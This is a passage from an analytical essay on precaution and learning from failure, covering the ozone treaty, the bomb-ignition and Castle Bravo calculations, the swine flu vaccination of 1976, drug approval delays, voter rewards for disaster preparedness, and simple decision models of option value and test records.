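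But the negotiators had all heard about the hole, although they had agreed to leave it out of their discussions. The *New York Times* printed a satellite map of it in November 1985, and television programmes showed NASA's animations. Robert Watson, the NASA scientist who chaired the international assessment of the ozone layer, showed delegates pictures of the hole at the talks. One delegate later compared this to evidence that a judge orders struck from the record after the jury has heard it. Watson thought the pictures particularly affected delegates from the European Community, which had led the opposition to controls. By July 1987 one team in Antarctica had published strong evidence that chlorine was involved.

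The dates partly support Benedick. Governments chose their two-year deadline before the *Nature* paper appeared, and the United States had already banned most CFC aerosols and joined the countries pressing for an agreement. Some kind of protocol was therefore likely around 1987 even without the discovery of the ozone hole. No one can measure how much the discovery strengthened it, but it can only have made holding out more awkward.

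The treaty's terms also suggest that governments did not yet believe CFCs were destroying the ozone layer. EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* (1993) records a commitment only to cut certain CFCs to 50% of 1986 levels by 1998. The proof came in March 1988, when an international panel reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had fallen between 1969 and 1986 and that CFCs and related chemicals had caused the Antarctic hole. In 1990 governments agreed to phase CFCs out entirely. Benedick explains that stabilising chlorine at existing levels would have made the Antarctic loss permanent. The 1987 treaty was therefore mostly anticipatory, but the stronger rules that put the ozone layer on course to recover were a reaction to measured damage.

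Action against spray cans in the 1970s came before anyone had measured damage to the ozone layer, but it was too limited to prevent that damage. Chlorine over Antarctica roughly tripled from its natural level with no visible effect, but ozone collapsed once chlorine passed about two parts per billion. Benedick says the collapse went unnoticed in American and Japanese satellite data because the software discarded readings so far below what the models predicted. NASA's ozone group had experimental maps of the decline by late 1984, so the software probably delayed the discovery by less than his account suggests. It is still a bad sign that models meant to provide foresight led people to distrust the evidence.

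Willi and colleagues calculated that if the world had begun replacing CFCs in 1975, the ozone hole would have been smaller and the ozone layer would have recovered sooner. Starting early matters because CFC-12, one of the main CFCs, stays in the air for about a century. They describe the replacement technology as available at the time, which is right for spray cans but optimistic for some other uses. For example, they assume that every use of the solvent CFC-113 could have stopped in 1975, but the replacement they describe was announced in 1988 and could take over only half of those uses within a year. Industry found many of the substitutes quickly once the treaty gave it a reason to look, and it might have done so earlier under an earlier treaty.

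### What theory can guarantee without a trial

Unlike almost everyone in these cases, the scientists who built the first atomic bomb faced a possible mistake that they could not have corrected later. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked whether the heat of the explosion could fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air. If fusion released energy faster than the hot air lost it, the reaction would spread through the whole atmosphere.

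Hans Bethe, another physicist on the project, soon calculated that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller later wrote out the full argument in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946), a report finished after the first test. They compared the energy that hot air would gain from fusion with the energy it would lose as radiation, deliberately assuming that nitrogen nuclei react much more readily than anyone had reason to believe. Even so, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains was lowest, at about 1.6, at a temperature far beyond what any bomb then under consideration could reach. The report still recommended more work, because the argument was complicated and lacked good experimental support.

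On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got about 15. They knew that neutrons would turn the lithium-6 in the bomb's fuel into tritium, which fuses easily, but they expected lithium-7, which made up most of the lithium, to do almost nothing. The fastest neutrons split lithium-7 as well, which produced more tritium and left a neutron free to cause further reactions. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that September.

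Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, discusses both calculations in *The Precipice* (2020) as a warning about how far to trust such work. Able physicists in the American weapons programme made both. The ignition calculation was easier to get right, partly because it only needed to show that one quantity stayed below another, so the physicists could cover gaps in their knowledge by exaggerating the danger. The Bravo designers had to predict the yield itself, which required knowing every reaction that mattered. They missed one, and their prediction was wrong by a factor of 2.5.

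A safety margin protects against errors in the quantities that people have thought to include. It protects against a missing mechanism only if the margin happens to be large enough. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg put this in terms of probability. The chance of disaster depends on whether the argument for safety is sound:

P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed) × P(flawed)

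Suppose physicists calculate that a test has a one in a billion chance of causing a catastrophe. Suppose also that one in 1,000 such calculations contains a serious mistake, and that when it does, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 100. The chance that the calculation is wrong and a catastrophe follows is then 1 in 100,000, which is ten thousand times the calculated risk. Beyond a certain point, a smaller result from the same calculation barely reduces the overall risk estimate, and only better checking can reduce it much further. The 1 in 100 is a guess, and critics could fairly say that it determines the answer.

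Physicists sometimes have better evidence than a calculation, because similar events have already happened in nature. When some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva might create something that would destroy the Earth, physicists reviewing its safety in 2008 pointed out that cosmic rays have been causing higher-energy collisions for billions of years. The Earth has survived them, and so have denser stars that would have been more vulnerable. The bomb's designers had no evidence this direct.

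### What the successes have in common

Three features recur in the successful cases: few actors had to agree, they gave up something of little value or with a good substitute, and people understood how the harm would come about. The ratings below are rough.

| Case | Few actors | Low cost | Clear mechanism | What raised the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Yes | Mostly | No | SV40 in polio vaccine |
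| Nuclear weapons in orbit | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1962 nuclear test in space |
| Blinding lasers | Fairly | Yes | Yes | Comparison with poison gas |
| Bombing from balloons | Yes | Only at first | Yes | New airships expected |
| Year 2000 faults | No | No | Yes | Early date errors |
| Large asteroids | Yes | Yes | Yes | Comet hitting Jupiter |
| CFCs, to 1987 | Few producers | Spray cans only | Mostly | Theory, then the ozone hole |

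Having little to give up seems to matter most, and that has to remain true over time. The balloon ban had all three features in 1899, but three major powers stopped supporting it once aircraft became useful. Lamberth and Scharre find that arms control succeeds most often for weapons that are "not especially valuable", which is discouraging for anyone hoping to restrain a technology that people badly want. The year 2000 repairs are the main exception. They were expensive and involved millions of organisations, but each was protecting itself from its own losses, so none had to trust the others.

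However, these cases are a poor sample. Historians know about them because they involved a conference, a treaty or a great deal of money. An engineer who abandons a dangerous design before it is built may leave only a memo, so the list almost certainly omits many small successes. Like studies of disasters, it also omits warnings about harm that never happened.

Ozone is the best-documented case, largely because people acted too late to prevent all the damage. Scientists can measure how much chlorine is in the air and what it does, so they can estimate what the treaty achieved. The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade, at 10.5 million square miles, because of unusual winds over Antarctica, according to The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). The NASA ozone researcher Paul Newman estimated that it could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting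 chemicals were still at their 2000 peak. Nobody can make a similar estimate for an epidemic that the Asilomar rules may have prevented.

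## What does acting early cost, and who rewards it?

In 1978, Harvard scientists had to take their insulin work to England because of precautions against an epidemic that may never have been possible. Aaron Wildavsky thought that a society that keeps accepting such burdens for uncertain protection ends up less safe.

### Wildavsky's case against anticipation

His argument starts from how often predictions of harm are wrong. Suppose experts list 100 possible hazards, of which only five are real, and nobody can tell which five. Guarding against each hazard costs $1 million, and repairing the damage from a real one costs $10 million. Guarding against all of them costs $100 million, while waiting and repairing the damage from the five real ones costs $50 million.

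The money spent on the other 95 is also unavailable when an unlisted hazard occurs. Wildavsky and Wildavsky argue in *Risk and Safety* that people cope with surprises by drawing on general resources such as wealth, knowledge and working organisations. They cite an estimate that a 15% rise in income protects a 45-year-old factory worker about as well as removing every hazard from his workplace. The estimate probably overstates the effect of income, since good health also helps people earn more.

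Suppressing one risk can raise another. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, describe how American regulators in the 1970s considered banning nitrites from cured meat because they can form carcinogens in the body. But nitrites also stop the growth of the bacterium that causes botulism, which is often fatal. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, argue more generally that cautious regulation protects people only if it does not use up many resources they need elsewhere or create significant new risks. Regulators can sometimes reduce both risks at once. Here they lowered the permitted amount of nitrites and required additives that block the harmful reaction, and within about a year nearly all bacon was free of measurable levels of these carcinogens.

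Finally, people learn less when they run fewer trials. In his 1979 letter, Wildavsky argued that the first models of any technology are unreliable and that later ones improve because people correct the mistakes. He doubted that the steam engine would have survived a demand for proof of safety. *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short 1990), a review of Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety*, explains that he developed this argument into a "rule of sacrifice", which holds that a whole system stays stable because its parts take risks and some of them fail. A market, for example, can do well while individual firms go bankrupt.

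Wildavsky made a narrow exception for dangers that people can both predict and counter. If they could do only one, his book still recommended mostly resilience. The letter's broader rule is to guard against the "most likely or most dangerous" evils and deal with the rest as they come. Wildavsky even said he would want to limit nuclear power if it were about to dominate the energy industry, because a country that relied on one source could not adapt if that source failed.

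The main reply is that his argument assumes people can survive their errors. If one of the five real hazards in the example would cost $1 billion instead of $10 million, waiting costs about ten times as much as guarding against everything. If it would destroy the society, there would be no later trial in which to use the lesson. The rule of sacrifice has the same limit, because it works only if the whole survives the failure of a part. Short points out that backups protect a system only if they don't fail together, and that in large, closely connected systems they often do. He also worried that damage to the natural world might become irreversible.

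The exception in Wildavsky's book only partly answers this reply, because it covers only dangers that people understand. A danger can be both unrecoverable and poorly understood, in which case his letter would support guarding against it but his book would not.

Short also doubts Wildavsky's historical argument that, because society keeps getting safer while new hazards keep appearing, the benefits of new things must outweigh their dangers. Scientists discovered many of these "new" hazards in things people were already using, and governments improved health by organising the monitoring that found them. Also, the people who suffer from an error are often not those who profit from the trial.

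### How common are false alarms?

If predictions of harm are mostly wrong, the history of regulation should contain many false alarms. In a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), Hansen and Tickner looked for them. The editors of an earlier volume had invited industry representatives to submit examples but received no suitable ones.

The two researchers searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They collected 88 cases that someone had called a false alarm, most of them from a few publications, including a book by Wildavsky. They accepted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave "high confidence", defined as at least 67%, that the risk did not exist. They relied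 on international expert panels where they could, and otherwise on national reviews or journal articles.

The counts below come from adding up their list.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
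| Action had to balance two risks | 6 | Nitrites in meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu, 1976 |

The other three false alarms were American. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture got farmers to plant extra maize because it expected a crop disease to do as much damage as it had in 1970. In 1977 the government required a cancer warning on saccharin, a sweetener that causes bladder cancer in rats by a mechanism that does not seem to operate in people. The FDA was slow to allow food irradiation, which kills germs and which reviewers have found safe for consumers.

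The count first appeared in Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. Cox (2007) replied in the same journal with *Regulatory False Positives*, objecting that they had labelled highly uncertain risks as real, for instance by treating regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions as true values and uncertain statistical associations as proof of cause. Some verdicts do look odd, such as counting the flavouring monosodium glutamate as a real risk although the FDA classes it as generally safe.

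The unsettled cases could change the false-alarm rate more than a few odd verdicts could. Of the 32 cases with a clear verdict, 4 were false alarms, or 12.5%. If all 32 unsettled cases also proved to be false alarms, the share would be 36 of 64, or 56%. The test also makes a false alarm hard to prove, since scientists can rarely show that something is harmless. Hansen and Tickner mention that the World Health Organization's cancer agency had placed only one substance in its "probably not carcinogenic" category.

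The definition also leaves out harm from alarms that regulators rejected. After a small study in 1998 suggested a link between the MMR vaccine and autism, fewer British parents had their children vaccinated, although health agencies kept recommending the vaccine.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is "misplaced", but their evidence supports only the narrower claim that critics of regulation have made many accusations they could not prove. It cannot show how often precaution goes wrong, because they started from a list of complaints, not a sample of regulations. Counting mistakes also gives each one the same weight. Talbot Page, whose 1978 work the National Academies discuss, argued that a reasonable doubt about safety may justify action if the possible harm is many times greater than the benefit. A regulator who followed this advice would cause quite a few false alarms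 and might still be right to follow it.

### The swine flu vaccination of 1976

In late January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, fell ill with a new strain of influenza, and one died. The virus resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918–19. As far as experts knew, every previous new strain had caused a major epidemic, usually after appearing at a low level late in the previous season.

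David Sencer, the director of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), recommended that the federal government buy enough vaccine for the whole population. Influenza pandemics had killed about 70,000 Americans in 1957 and 33,000 in 1968. President Gerald Ford, who later said "I think you ought to gamble on the side of caution", announced the programme on 24 March and asked Congress for $135 million.

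One member of the CDC's advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. The committee did not discuss this in its formal session. By some accounts, Sencer and a few others dismissed it during a break because they thought it would take too long to distribute the vaccine once people were falling ill. They had some reason to think so, since in 1957 health workers had given only about a quarter of the doses before the worst outbreaks began. But there was evidence before the vaccinations started that the new virus was mild. When British researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, four had minor symptoms and two had none.

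The epidemic never came. In December, after about 40 million people had received the vaccine, the CDC suspended the programme because of reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare disorder in which the immune system attacks the nerves. By then the CDC knew of 107 cases, including six deaths. The syndrome affected about one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. These rates imply 200 to 400 cases among the 40 million, of which at most about 40 would have happened without the vaccine. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed, and the government paid $83 million in compensation on top of the more than $100 million it had spent on the programme.

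Hansen and Tickner think the decision was defensible given what scientists knew at the time. That seems right about making the vaccine, which officials had to order months ahead, but less convincing about injecting people before anyone had seen a second outbreak. By autumn, doctors could have watched for the virus while the doses sat in storage. A fast epidemic might then have killed people still waiting for an injection, but storing the vaccine would have spared nearly everyone who developed the syndrome because of it.

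### Lives lost to slow drug approval

Frances Kelsey protected thousands of American families by delaying the approval of thalidomide, but the same kind of delay leads to deaths when the drug is safe and effective.

In the early 1970s the pharmacologist William Wardell found that many useful medicines reached British patients years before they reached American ones, a gap critics called the drug lag. The economist Sam Peltzman was one of the critics who blamed the 1962 amendments for the fall in new drugs, and he argued in 1973 that the amendments had not noticeably reduced the share of new drugs that did not work.

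The best-known example is beta-blockers, which reduce deaths after a heart attack. Wardell estimated that one of them, practolol, could save 10,000 American lives a year. The FDA did not approve a beta-blocker for this purpose until 1981, although a large trial had found fewer deaths among patients given practolol in 1975. But by then British doctors had discovered that practolol could badly damage the eyes, and its maker soon withdrew it from general use. American patients probably lost years of benefit from beta-blockers, but the delay also spared them practolol's side effects.

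Estimates of total deaths from delay vary enormously because they depend on guesses about what doctors would have prescribed under looser rules and how many dangerous drugs those rules would have let through. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) addresses a more manageable question: how large a chance of approving a useless drug a regulator should accept to minimise the combined harm from approving useless drugs and rejecting effective ones. The conventional limit is 2.5%. The paper calculates that it should be about 24–28% for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, and 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer, which is less deadly. On these figures, regulators who apply the 2.5% limit to every disease are far too cautious about some drugs and slightly too permissive about others.

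The original drug lag has mostly disappeared. Since 1992, fees from drug companies have paid for more FDA reviewers, and many new medicines now reach the United States before Europe.

### What voters reward

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether American voters reward governments for preparing for disasters. They combined results from the five presidential elections between 1988 and 2004 in more than 3,000 counties with records of federal disaster spending and estimates of disaster damage. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost their crops, from preparedness, such as flood control. After allowing for the national result each year, they compared each county with itself at other elections so that lasting differences between counties would not distort the results.

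Relief spending won votes for the president's party, but preparedness spending had no detectable effect, even when officials began and finished a project within one presidential term. If a county's relief spending rose from $1 to $10 per person over the three years before an election, the party gained about 0.77 percentage points there, which works out to about $27,000 per extra vote. Between 1985 and 2004 the federal government spent about $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million a year on preparedness.

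Healy and Malhotra then estimated how much damage preparedness spending prevented. Counties that spent 1% more on preparedness over two four-year election cycles had about 0.105% less damage in the next. Nationally, 1% of preparedness spending was $6.7 million and 0.105% of the damage was about $49.4 million, so each dollar prevented roughly $7.37 of damage within one cycle. Flood defences keep working after that, but they wear out, and money saved later is worth less than money saved now. They therefore reduced the benefit by about a third for each cycle, starting with the first, and added up the results to reach about $15 for every dollar spent.

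The $15 figure is rough, and the margin of error in the regression implies a range of about $3 to $27. It is also an average, and the next dollar would probably save less if officials had already chosen the best projects. But the damage figures cover only property and crops, so the estimate leaves out any lives that preparation saved.

Voters may support prevention even if they don't reward politicians for it. When Healy and Malhotra separated relief spending by type, they found that only direct payments to individuals won votes. Shared benefits such as clearing debris won none. Voters may reward money that reaches them personally, which preparedness spending rarely does. Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) describes newer research that found support for prevention in surveys and in votes. It also cites a 2023 survey that asked voters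 to divide $100 million between prevention and relief. The median share for prevention was 48%, far more than the government gives it.

French local politics looks more like Healy and Malhotra's account. According to *Natural disasters and voter gratitude* (2024), prevention plans reduced the damage disasters did to local budgets, but voters did not reward incumbents for them. People can favour prevention when asked about it and still not notice, at the next election, which politician provided it.

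### The preparedness paradox

Healy and Malhotra suggest that this is partly because voters cannot see how much damage a disaster would have done without the spending. The same difficulty is behind the preparedness paradox, in which people conclude that successful preparation was a waste because it removed the evidence that it was needed, as happened with the Year 2000 repairs.

Suppose people think it 50% likely that a new virus is dangerous, and that a dangerous virus would cause an epidemic within a year 80% of the time. If nobody does anything and no epidemic comes, they should lower their estimate to about 17%. Now suppose the government vaccinates everyone with a perfect vaccine. No epidemic would come whether or not the virus was dangerous, so a quiet year is no evidence and the estimate should stay at 50%. People who forget about the vaccine will lower their estimate to 17% anyway,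 and may refuse to pay for the next vaccine.

Officials can also exploit this uncertainty by claiming credit for preventing a disaster that was never coming. The claim is easier to check when some people went without protection. In 1976 about four-fifths of Americans did not get the swine flu vaccine, and the virus did not reappear anywhere in the world that winter, so officials could hardly claim that vaccination had stopped it.

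People can blame an agency for a false alarm much more easily than they can credit it for preventing a disaster. The people who developed Guillain-Barré syndrome in 1976 knew they had been harmed and whom to sue, and Sencer lost his job within months of the programme's end. If there had been an epidemic and the vaccine had saved 30,000 people, none of them could have known that it had saved them. Even admitting that a hazard exists can be risky for an agency. Hansen and Tickner cite a 1987 argument by David Ozonoff and Leslie Boden that the public will then expect the agency to fix the problem and may ask why it did not act sooner, while the industry responsible may accuse it of causing hysteria.

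Fear of blame can also make officials more cautious. If the FDA approves a harmful drug, the injured patients can point to the decision that hurt them, but patients who die waiting for a good drug seldom know that it exists. Officials therefore have reason to be too cautious when caution means refusing permission, and not cautious enough when it means spending money or vaccinating healthy people. This can change if the people harmed by a delay organize. In October 1988 AIDS activists, many of them ill, surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs, and that month the agency announced quicker procedures for treatments of life-threatening diseases.

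## When does it pay to act before the first failure?

Regulators cause deaths both when they delay a good drug and when they approve a harmful one, and no rule can prevent every mistake of both kinds. A few simple models can show which mistake is worse in a given case and what someone would need to know to tell. The models leave out nearly all the politics, but using them requires people to state how large a loss they fear and how they expect to learn about it.

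### How many failures can a society afford?

Imagine a technology that becomes safe only after people have learned from n failures. Each failure has a probability q of being terminal, which here means that nobody is left able to learn from it. If the failures are independent, the chance of getting through all the lessons is:

P(survival) = (1 − q)^n

| Failures needed | q = 0.1% | q = 1% | q = 10% |
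|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.5% | 95% | 59% |
| 20 | 98% | 82% | 12% |
| 60 | 94% | 55% | 0.2% |

The bottom row is close to the number of fatal accidents US airlines had between 1987 and 2000. For airlines, q was practically zero. If it had been 10%, learning the same way would almost certainly have ended in disaster. Bostrom calls the reactive approach unworkable in this situation, and people who expect irrecoverable failures from advanced AI are in effect claiming that its q is high.

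Reducing the number of failures an industry needs to learn from can help more than making each failure safer. At q = 10%, cutting that number, n, from 20 to 5 raises the chance of survival from 12% to 59%, while halving q raises it only to 36%. An industry can reduce n by learning from near misses and by drawing general rules from each accident, as the engineer did with the burst boiler. It can reduce q by keeping installations small and separate.

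The formula treats q as constant, which is probably optimistic for a technology that keeps growing more powerful. If q starts at zero and rises by half a percentage point with each failure, the chance of surviving the first five failures is 95%, but the chance of surviving all twenty is 37%. Surviving the early failures would therefore be a poor guide to the risk from later ones.

In practice nobody knows q either. If it is equally likely to be 1% or 10%, the chance of surviving twenty failures is the average of 82% and 12%, or 47%. This is higher than the 32% the formula gives for the average q of 5.5%. Someone who has already survived twenty failures has good reason to think q is 1%.

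### Waiting to find out

People can also wait to use a technology until they know more about it. Suppose a technology brings a gain of 1 in each of two periods. With probability p = 0.1 it is dangerous, in which case using it causes a one-time loss of L, whichever period people start in. Those who wait give up the first period's gain, but researchers study the technology in the meantime and, if it is dangerous, discover this with probability d = 0.8.

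Using it now = 2 − pL

Waiting = (1 − p) + p(1 − d)(1 − L)

In the formula for waiting, 1 − p is the probability that the technology is safe, in which case people collect the gain in the second period. The rest of the formula covers the case in which the technology is dangerous and the researchers miss the danger, so people get both the gain and the loss. If the researchers find the danger, nobody uses the technology and the result is zero.

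With these numbers, using the technology now is worth 2 − 0.1L, waiting is worth 0.92 − 0.02L, and never using it is worth 0. Waiting is better than using it now when L exceeds 13.5.

| Possible loss L | Use now | Wait, then use unless research finds danger | Never use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | **1.50** | 0.82 | 0 |
| 13.5 | **0.65** | **0.65** | 0 |
| 30 | −1.00 | **0.32** | 0 |
| 60 | −4.00 | −0.28 | **0** |

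When L is above 46, even a clean result from the researchers is not enough to justify the risk. It reduces the probability of danger from 10% to about 2.2%, and 2.2% of a loss that large is more than the remaining gain of 1.

In general, waiting beats immediate use when L > 1 + 1/(pd). If d is zero, no loss is large enough to satisfy this. Waiting is then worth exactly 1 less than immediate use, because people face the same danger a period later and have learned nothing. A government that bans a technology for a year without funding research loses a year of the technology's benefits and gains nothing, unless people use the time to build safeguards. If the danger is serious enough to rule out immediate use, the ban should last until people know more.

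Research also has to be fairly good for waiting to be the best of the three options. With p at 10%, researchers must have at least a 53% chance of finding a real danger. If their chance is lower, it is better to use the technology now when L is below 20 and never to use it when L is above 20.

The threshold of 13.5 looks high because the technology lasts only two periods, so a delay of one period loses half of its total yield. If it lasted fifty periods, with the same p and d, waiting one period would be worthwhile once L exceeded 61.5, which is only about 1.2 times the total yield, compared with almost seven times in the two-period case. A short delay is therefore much easier to justify for a technology that people expect to use for decades, provided the research can be done during the delay.

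### How small a danger is worth attention?

The threshold can also be expressed as a probability. If L is about 1,000 times the gain from one period, waiting is worthwhile when the probability of danger is above roughly 1 in 800. If L is a million times the gain, the threshold is 1 in 800,000. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) argues more generally that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less probable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He concludes that in a dispute about a catastrophic risk, the heavier burden of proof falls on those who want to dismiss it. He wrote this about AI, but compares it to an emergency room, where doctors accept many false alarms so that they miss as few heart attacks as possible.

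The principle is sound, but it justifies paying attention to a danger more easily than it justifies giving something up. Suppose that researchers in the two-period example could test the technology without any delay, at a cost of 0.01. With L at 13.5, the test would be worthwhile if the probability of danger were above about 1 in 900, whereas a delay of a whole period is worthwhile only above 1 in 10. Someone can therefore consistently believe that a danger deserves a research programme but does not yet deserve a ban.

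The model is also hard to apply when the possible loss is very large. If L is a million, people should not use the technology until the remaining probability of danger is below about one in a million, and nobody can estimate such a probability reliably for anything new. A critic who imagines a large enough loss could therefore block almost any invention. The model makes this too easy because it assigns a value of zero to never using the technology, as if doing without it were safe. A society that refuses a new vaccine may suffer the epidemic the vaccine would have stopped. If not using the technology carries its own probability r of the same loss, only the difference between p and r counts against using it.

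### Option value

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied decisions about land and showed that delaying a decision has an extra benefit when people cannot undo it and expect to learn more about its effects. People now usually call this benefit option value or quasi-option value.

*Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) gives a simplified version. A planner decides in each of two periods whether to develop a tract of wild land. Development is permanent. At the start, the planner knows what development and preservation are worth in the first period, but not what they will be worth in the second. If no new information will arrive before the second period, the planner can only compare the average future benefits of the two choices. If the planner will learn the second-period values before that period, leaving the land alone at first allows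 them to take whichever choice turns out better.

Option value = average of the better choice − better of the two averages

Suppose preserved land will be worth either 10 or 0 in the second period, with equal probability, and developed land will be worth 6. Preserved land is worth 5 on average, so a planner who must commit now does best by developing, for a value of 6. A planner who can wait and see will preserve the land if it turns out to be worth 10 and develop it otherwise, for an average of 8. The option value is the difference, 2, so developing today is worthwhile only if its immediate benefit exceeds that of preservation by more than 2. This holds even if the planner is not averse to risk, because the option value comes entirely from being able to choose later.

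Fisher and Hanemann's example is a wild grass related to maize, which botanists found in the mountains of the Mexican state of Jalisco. Because the plant is perennial and resists several virus diseases, breeders might use it to improve maize. The economists assumed a 25% chance that preserving its habitat would bring any such benefit. Using partly invented figures, they put the expected future benefit at $3.1 billion for developing the land and $0.76 billion for preserving it. The option value was still $0.33 billion. A planner who ignored it would develop the land if doing so were even slightly more profitable in the present.

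A positive option value is not enough to justify waiting. In the technology example with L = 5, a period of research raises the value of holding back from 0.50 to 0.82, so the option value is 0.32. But holding back also gives up the first period's gain of 1, so people should use the technology immediately. Campaigners for delay sometimes argue as if any positive option value justified waiting.

The theory assumes that the planner learns just as much whether or not the land is developed, which Fisher and Hanemann call a "very important assumption". Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls this "independent learning". The assumption fits the wild grass, since botanists learn about a plant by studying it, and bulldozing its habitat teaches them nothing. But engineers learned what made boilers burst largely by running boilers, so it fits the steam engine poorly. In these terms, Wildavsky's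 objection to anticipation is that most learning depends on use.

A small trial can sometimes get around this problem. Suppose L = 15 and waiting teaches nothing, but using the technology at 5% of full scale for one period reveals a danger with the same 80% probability. If harm is proportional to scale, running the trial and then moving to full use unless it reveals a danger is worth about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for immediate full use and 0 for never using the technology. But if a small trial can cause the whole loss, the same plan is worth about −0.5, which is worse than never using the technology. So whether cautious experiments are a good substitute for foresight depends on whether a small experiment can cause a large loss.

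Precaution can be irreversible too. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, points out in its guidance on cost–benefit analysis that some investments cannot easily be converted to another use. If a government closes a power station or builds a sea wall and later learns that it did not need to, it cannot get the money back. Option value therefore favours whichever choice is easier to undo, which is often, but not always, the cautious one.

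### Does the prospect of better science justify caution?

Many environmental hazards build up gradually, unlike the damage from bulldozing a valley. In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) consider a good that may turn out to be toxic, where the damage depends on how much people consume over two periods, as it does with greenhouse gases. They compare two societies that face the same risk, only one of which will get a better scientific estimate of the damage before the second period. They ask whether the society expecting the better estimate should consume less now than the other.

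A society that expects better science has reasons both to wait and to act now. It can do less now because it will be able to cut back later by an amount based on the evidence. But its later consumption will be less predictable, because it will depend on what scientists find. People who save more when their future income becomes uncertain would, for the same reason, want to cut back now.

Economists measure these attitudes from a utility function v, which gives the benefit people get from each level of consumption:

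Risk aversion = −v″ / v′

Prudence = −v‴ / v″

Risk aversion measures how much people dislike a gamble, and prudence measures how strongly they respond to future risk by saving. Gollier and colleagues found that the prospect of better science justifies earlier prevention only if prudence is more than twice risk aversion. For one widely used family of utility functions, risk aversion at consumption x is γ/x and prudence is (γ + 1)/x, where γ is a constant, so the condition holds only if γ < 1. Economists commonly use values of 1 or more. At γ = 2, prudence is 3/x and twice risk aversion is 4/x, so a society expecting better science should consume more of the potentially harmful good today than it otherwise would.

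This result counts against the claim that scientific uncertainty is in itself a reason for caution. Adding a rule that people cannot undo their past consumption made little difference to the result. Gollier and colleagues describe their conditions for precaution as "quite restrictive but plausible". In a book chapter, Gollier and Treich say that the advice to stay flexible when uncertainty is greater has a "weak economic basis", because other effects can outweigh it. Their *Precautionary principle* mentions another effect that could support caution, ambiguity aversion, a dislike of gambles with unknown odds. It also warns that interest groups can exploit a lack of evidence, for instance to keep out foreign goods.

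The result does not carry over well to terminal failures. In Gollier and colleagues' model, people who consumed too much in the first period can make up for it by consuming less in the second, and they lose comfort as a result. After a catastrophe there may be no second period. Arrow and Fisher's model of permanent development is a closer match, and in it the prospect of learning never justifies committing earlier. The two models differ mostly in whether later restraint can compensate for an early mistake, which it partly can for climate change.

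### What a clean test record can prove

Both kinds of model assume that researchers can find a danger before it does harm. The obvious method is to test the technology many times and see whether it fails. If it fails in each trial with probability x, the chance of no failures in N trials is (1 − x)^N. This chance falls to 5% when x is about 3/N, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%, and after 3,000 it is about 0.1%.

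Even these modest assurances require many tests. Before the *Challenger* accident, according to Price, NASA's managers said they aimed for a shuttle that would fail catastrophically once in 100,000 flights. Engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman asked put the risk at about 1 in 100. The shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. By the rule of three, this record was compatible with a failure rate as high as 1 in 8, so, like any short record without a disaster, it could hardly show whether the managers or the engineers were right.

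Price roughly estimates that commercial flying has one serious accident per 10 million flights, and suggests this rate as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk for a technology that could threaten the human species. Demonstrating that rate takes about 30 million flights without a serious accident. The world's airlines fly that many in ten months, but no developer of a new system could run as many realistic trials before release.

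Software makes the problem worse, as Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini explained in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They calculated that, without other evidence, a program that has run for t hours without failing has roughly an even chance of running for another t hours. Regulators expect the most critical systems on an airliner to fail catastrophically no more than about once in a billion hours, or 114,000 years. Even 1,000 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each would take more than 300 years to accumulate that much experience. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that nobody can establish such reliability by testing a program before it enters service. They found that other evidence engineers rely on, such as a good record with similar programs, helps but falls far short of what the target requires.

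The rule of three also assumes that the trials resemble real use and are independent of each other. A program usually gives the same answer to the same input, so repeating a test usually adds nothing. Faults that survive testing tend to lie in unusual combinations of inputs that testers are unlikely to think of. Repairing a fault changes the program, so strictly speaking the count of clean trials starts again.

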